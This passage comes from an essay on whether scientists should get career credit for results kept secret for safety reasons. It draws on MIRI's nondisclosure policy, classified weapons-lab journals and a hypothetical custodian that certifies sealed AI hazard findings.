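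The policy did not stop MIRI from growing at first. The institute's *2018 in review* (2019) reports three additional research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and forecasts six to eight hires by the end of 2019. This is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy, because the policy was only months old and MIRI had published openly for years before it. MIRI also had less need of candidates' publications because it could watch many of them work in person. In the summer of 2018 it had six interns and thirty summer fellows, and it helped run four-and-a-half-day workshops for programmers. One researcher who joined after an internship at OpenAI arranged for his own work to remain public by default, so the policy allowed exceptions.

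In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed and that its leaders were looking for other approaches. Ambitious research often fails, and researchers who work in public can show how their work failed. Most of the work in MIRI's programme had been private, so another employer could not easily tell whether a particular researcher had explored a hard problem well or had wasted three years.

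### Reputation inside the weapons laboratories

American nuclear weapons laboratories have had to give scientists credit for secret work since the 1940s. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes the "classified community" they developed, with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. A physicist could present a result, have it criticised and become known for it among colleagues with security clearances. Some of the work later reached the public. Manley (1950), in *Secret science*, explains that scientists themselves judged between security and openness in atomic energy, but he sympathises with authors who could only wait while the declassification system processed their papers.

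The best figures on secret peer review are for the *Journal of Defense Research*, a classified quarterly that the Defense Department began publishing in 1969. A Pentagon committee wanted to close it as a security risk, and the Defense Science Board (1985), a panel of outside advisers, examined whether it was worth keeping. Referees rejected 32% of the papers, accepted 48% with changes and accepted 20% as they stood. Of the journal's roughly 1,200 copies, some 60% went to military contractors and 34% to the department itself. Only 3%, or about 36 copies, went to the Energy Department's laboratories, which include Los Alamos and Livermore.

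The panel called the journal essential and said it was the most effective way to avoid repeating earlier work, but offered no measurements to support this. It met only once, and its members were defence scientists and engineers, many of whom already knew the journal. Still, the journal rejects a third of the papers submitted to it, so an author could reasonably count acceptance as an achievement.

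People without clearance could see almost nothing of the achievement. Every paper was classified, and the panel recommended ending even the unclassified abstracts because their benefit did not justify the risk. Later journals have had the same limitation. In 2013 US intelligence agencies founded the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*. NITRD, the government's programme for coordinating computing research, explained in its call for authors that people doing secret work on cybersecurity had had no widely recognised, high-quality place to publish. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*, the public eventually obtained redacted tables of contents for the first three volumes through a freedom of information request.

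Weapons scientists noticed that secrecy affected their careers. Debra Rosenthal interviewed staff at Los Alamos and Sandia for *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990), and the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, reproduces passages from the book. Staff could not list classified projects on a public résumé, and some academics refused to send them drafts of new papers. One man told her, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." A young weapons designer complained that his group had no peer review and that people could do very bad work without anyone knowing.

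His complaint doesn't fit well with Westwick's account of a community with conferences and committees. But it is only one unhappy designer's view, and a disarmament group may have chosen the gloomiest passages. Both accounts could also be true, since a laboratory can have committees that review large programmes and small groups whose daily work no outsider reads. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, quoted on the same page, found that secrecy made the scientists a privileged but somewhat isolated elite, loyal to their group. Belonging to that elite gives scientists a kind of reputation, which is comfortable for those who stay.

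The copies of the *Journal of Defense Research* that went to contractors reached many possible employers, so a cleared weapons engineer could change jobs and keep some of her reputation. AI researchers lack this advantage because each company keeps its secrets from the others. If Ruth had found her method at one of them, her colleagues would know how good it was, but a competitor considering her application could not ask them about it. Secrecy can also divide people within a company. Wasil and colleagues describe one AI laboratory that shared sensitive information only with staff who needed it for their work. A secret journal that several AI companies could read would help researchers keep some of their reputation when they changed jobs, but each company would have to show its best ideas to its rivals.

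### Whether a secret should earn credit

Supporters of sealed claims can argue that the claims only have to change the decisions of people who are already hesitating to publish. Suppose Ruth would give up a third of the credit for her discovery to avoid causing harm, but not two thirds. She would publish if silence meant losing two thirds, but keep quiet if a certificate reduced the loss to a third, even though she would still get less credit than by publishing. No committee has to treat a sealed result as equal to an open one. Partnership on AI describes how the present system works against such people: a talented young researcher may prefer an employer with no risk review, because publishing everything is better for her career.

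The opposite view is that credit should reward only shared knowledge, since nobody can build on Ruth's sealed file or find mistakes in it. If she could get credit while keeping her result secret, companies would surely want the same for results they withheld only for profit. Partnership on AI anticipates this too, giving the example of a firm that protects its intellectual property under the guise of social responsibility.

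On this view, a hidden result is not yet a contribution to science, which seems correct. But Ruth has served the public by keeping the recipe away from criminals, and a university could reward that separately by extending her contract or funding her next project. It could leave the credit for the method to whoever eventually shares it.

People who trust expert custodians can point out that committees seldom judge research by reading it. They rely on specialists' letters and journal names, which indicate that a few people read the work and approved. A certificate from experts who had tested Ruth's method would be the same kind of evidence, and possibly better, since few referees run the code. However, it cannot replace the testing that follows publication, when hundreds of readers try a method in conditions the referees never considered. A committee should therefore treat the certificate,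 however old, like a newly accepted paper.

The most serious objection is that such certificates would reward people for producing hazards. A student who saw Ruth get a post might go looking for a dangerous method. Publication already rewards dangerous discoveries, but certificates could also attract people who would never have dared to publish. Custodians could reduce this incentive by grading the quality of the science, not the size of the danger. They could also refuse projects in which researchers set out to find a hazard without consulting anyone first. Wasil and colleagues want researchers to consult a review board before starting a project, which would give custodians a record of who did.

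Secrecy also protects inflated claims. Hoke recalls in *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath* that the Livermore laboratory tested an X-ray laser called Excalibur underground in December 1983. Within days the physicist Edward Teller told the president's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design at Livermore, thought this far too optimistic and drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. Physicists later found that the detectors had made the laser seem brighter than it was.

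Specialists with access to the secret work did find the error, so secret review can work. It failed when their findings had to reach the people who would act on them, which is also where Ruth's committee would be most vulnerable. A custodian should therefore send its experts' verdict directly to the committee, including any disagreement, and not let Ruth or her employer summarise it. It should also publish how many claims it rejects, because a certificate is meaningless if the body issuing it has never turned anyone down.

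Sealed results also lead to duplicated work, as MIRI conceded when it adopted its policy. While Ruth's file sits with the custodian, other teams may spend years finding the same method, and each team that finds it could also leak it. The custodian cannot warn them without revealing that a solution exists, but it can compare the files it holds and spot duplicates that no claimant could see alone. If three teams deposit the same method within a year, the custodian knows the secret is unlikely to last and can press for a defence sooner.

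Finally, secrecy may keep safety researchers from the evidence they need. Wasil and colleagues accept that their repository could slow the release of safety research, and propose letting authors appeal if they can show that publication would do more good than harm. *Security Classification of Information*, a study of government secrecy, lists wrong decisions by officials who were denied relevant facts as one of secrecy's harms.

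In Ruth's case, the people most likely to make such a decision are the developers of freely available models. A company that doesn't know about her method may test a small model, find it harmless and release it, and nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it. To avoid this mistake, the company needs good reason to believe that a weekend's retraining can make the model dangerous, but it doesn't need the recipe. The custodian could run Ruth's method on the unreleased model and report the score. If the company then delayed the release, it could say so in a letter to Ruth's promotion committee, which would then have evidence from outside the custodian that her undisclosed method had been useful.
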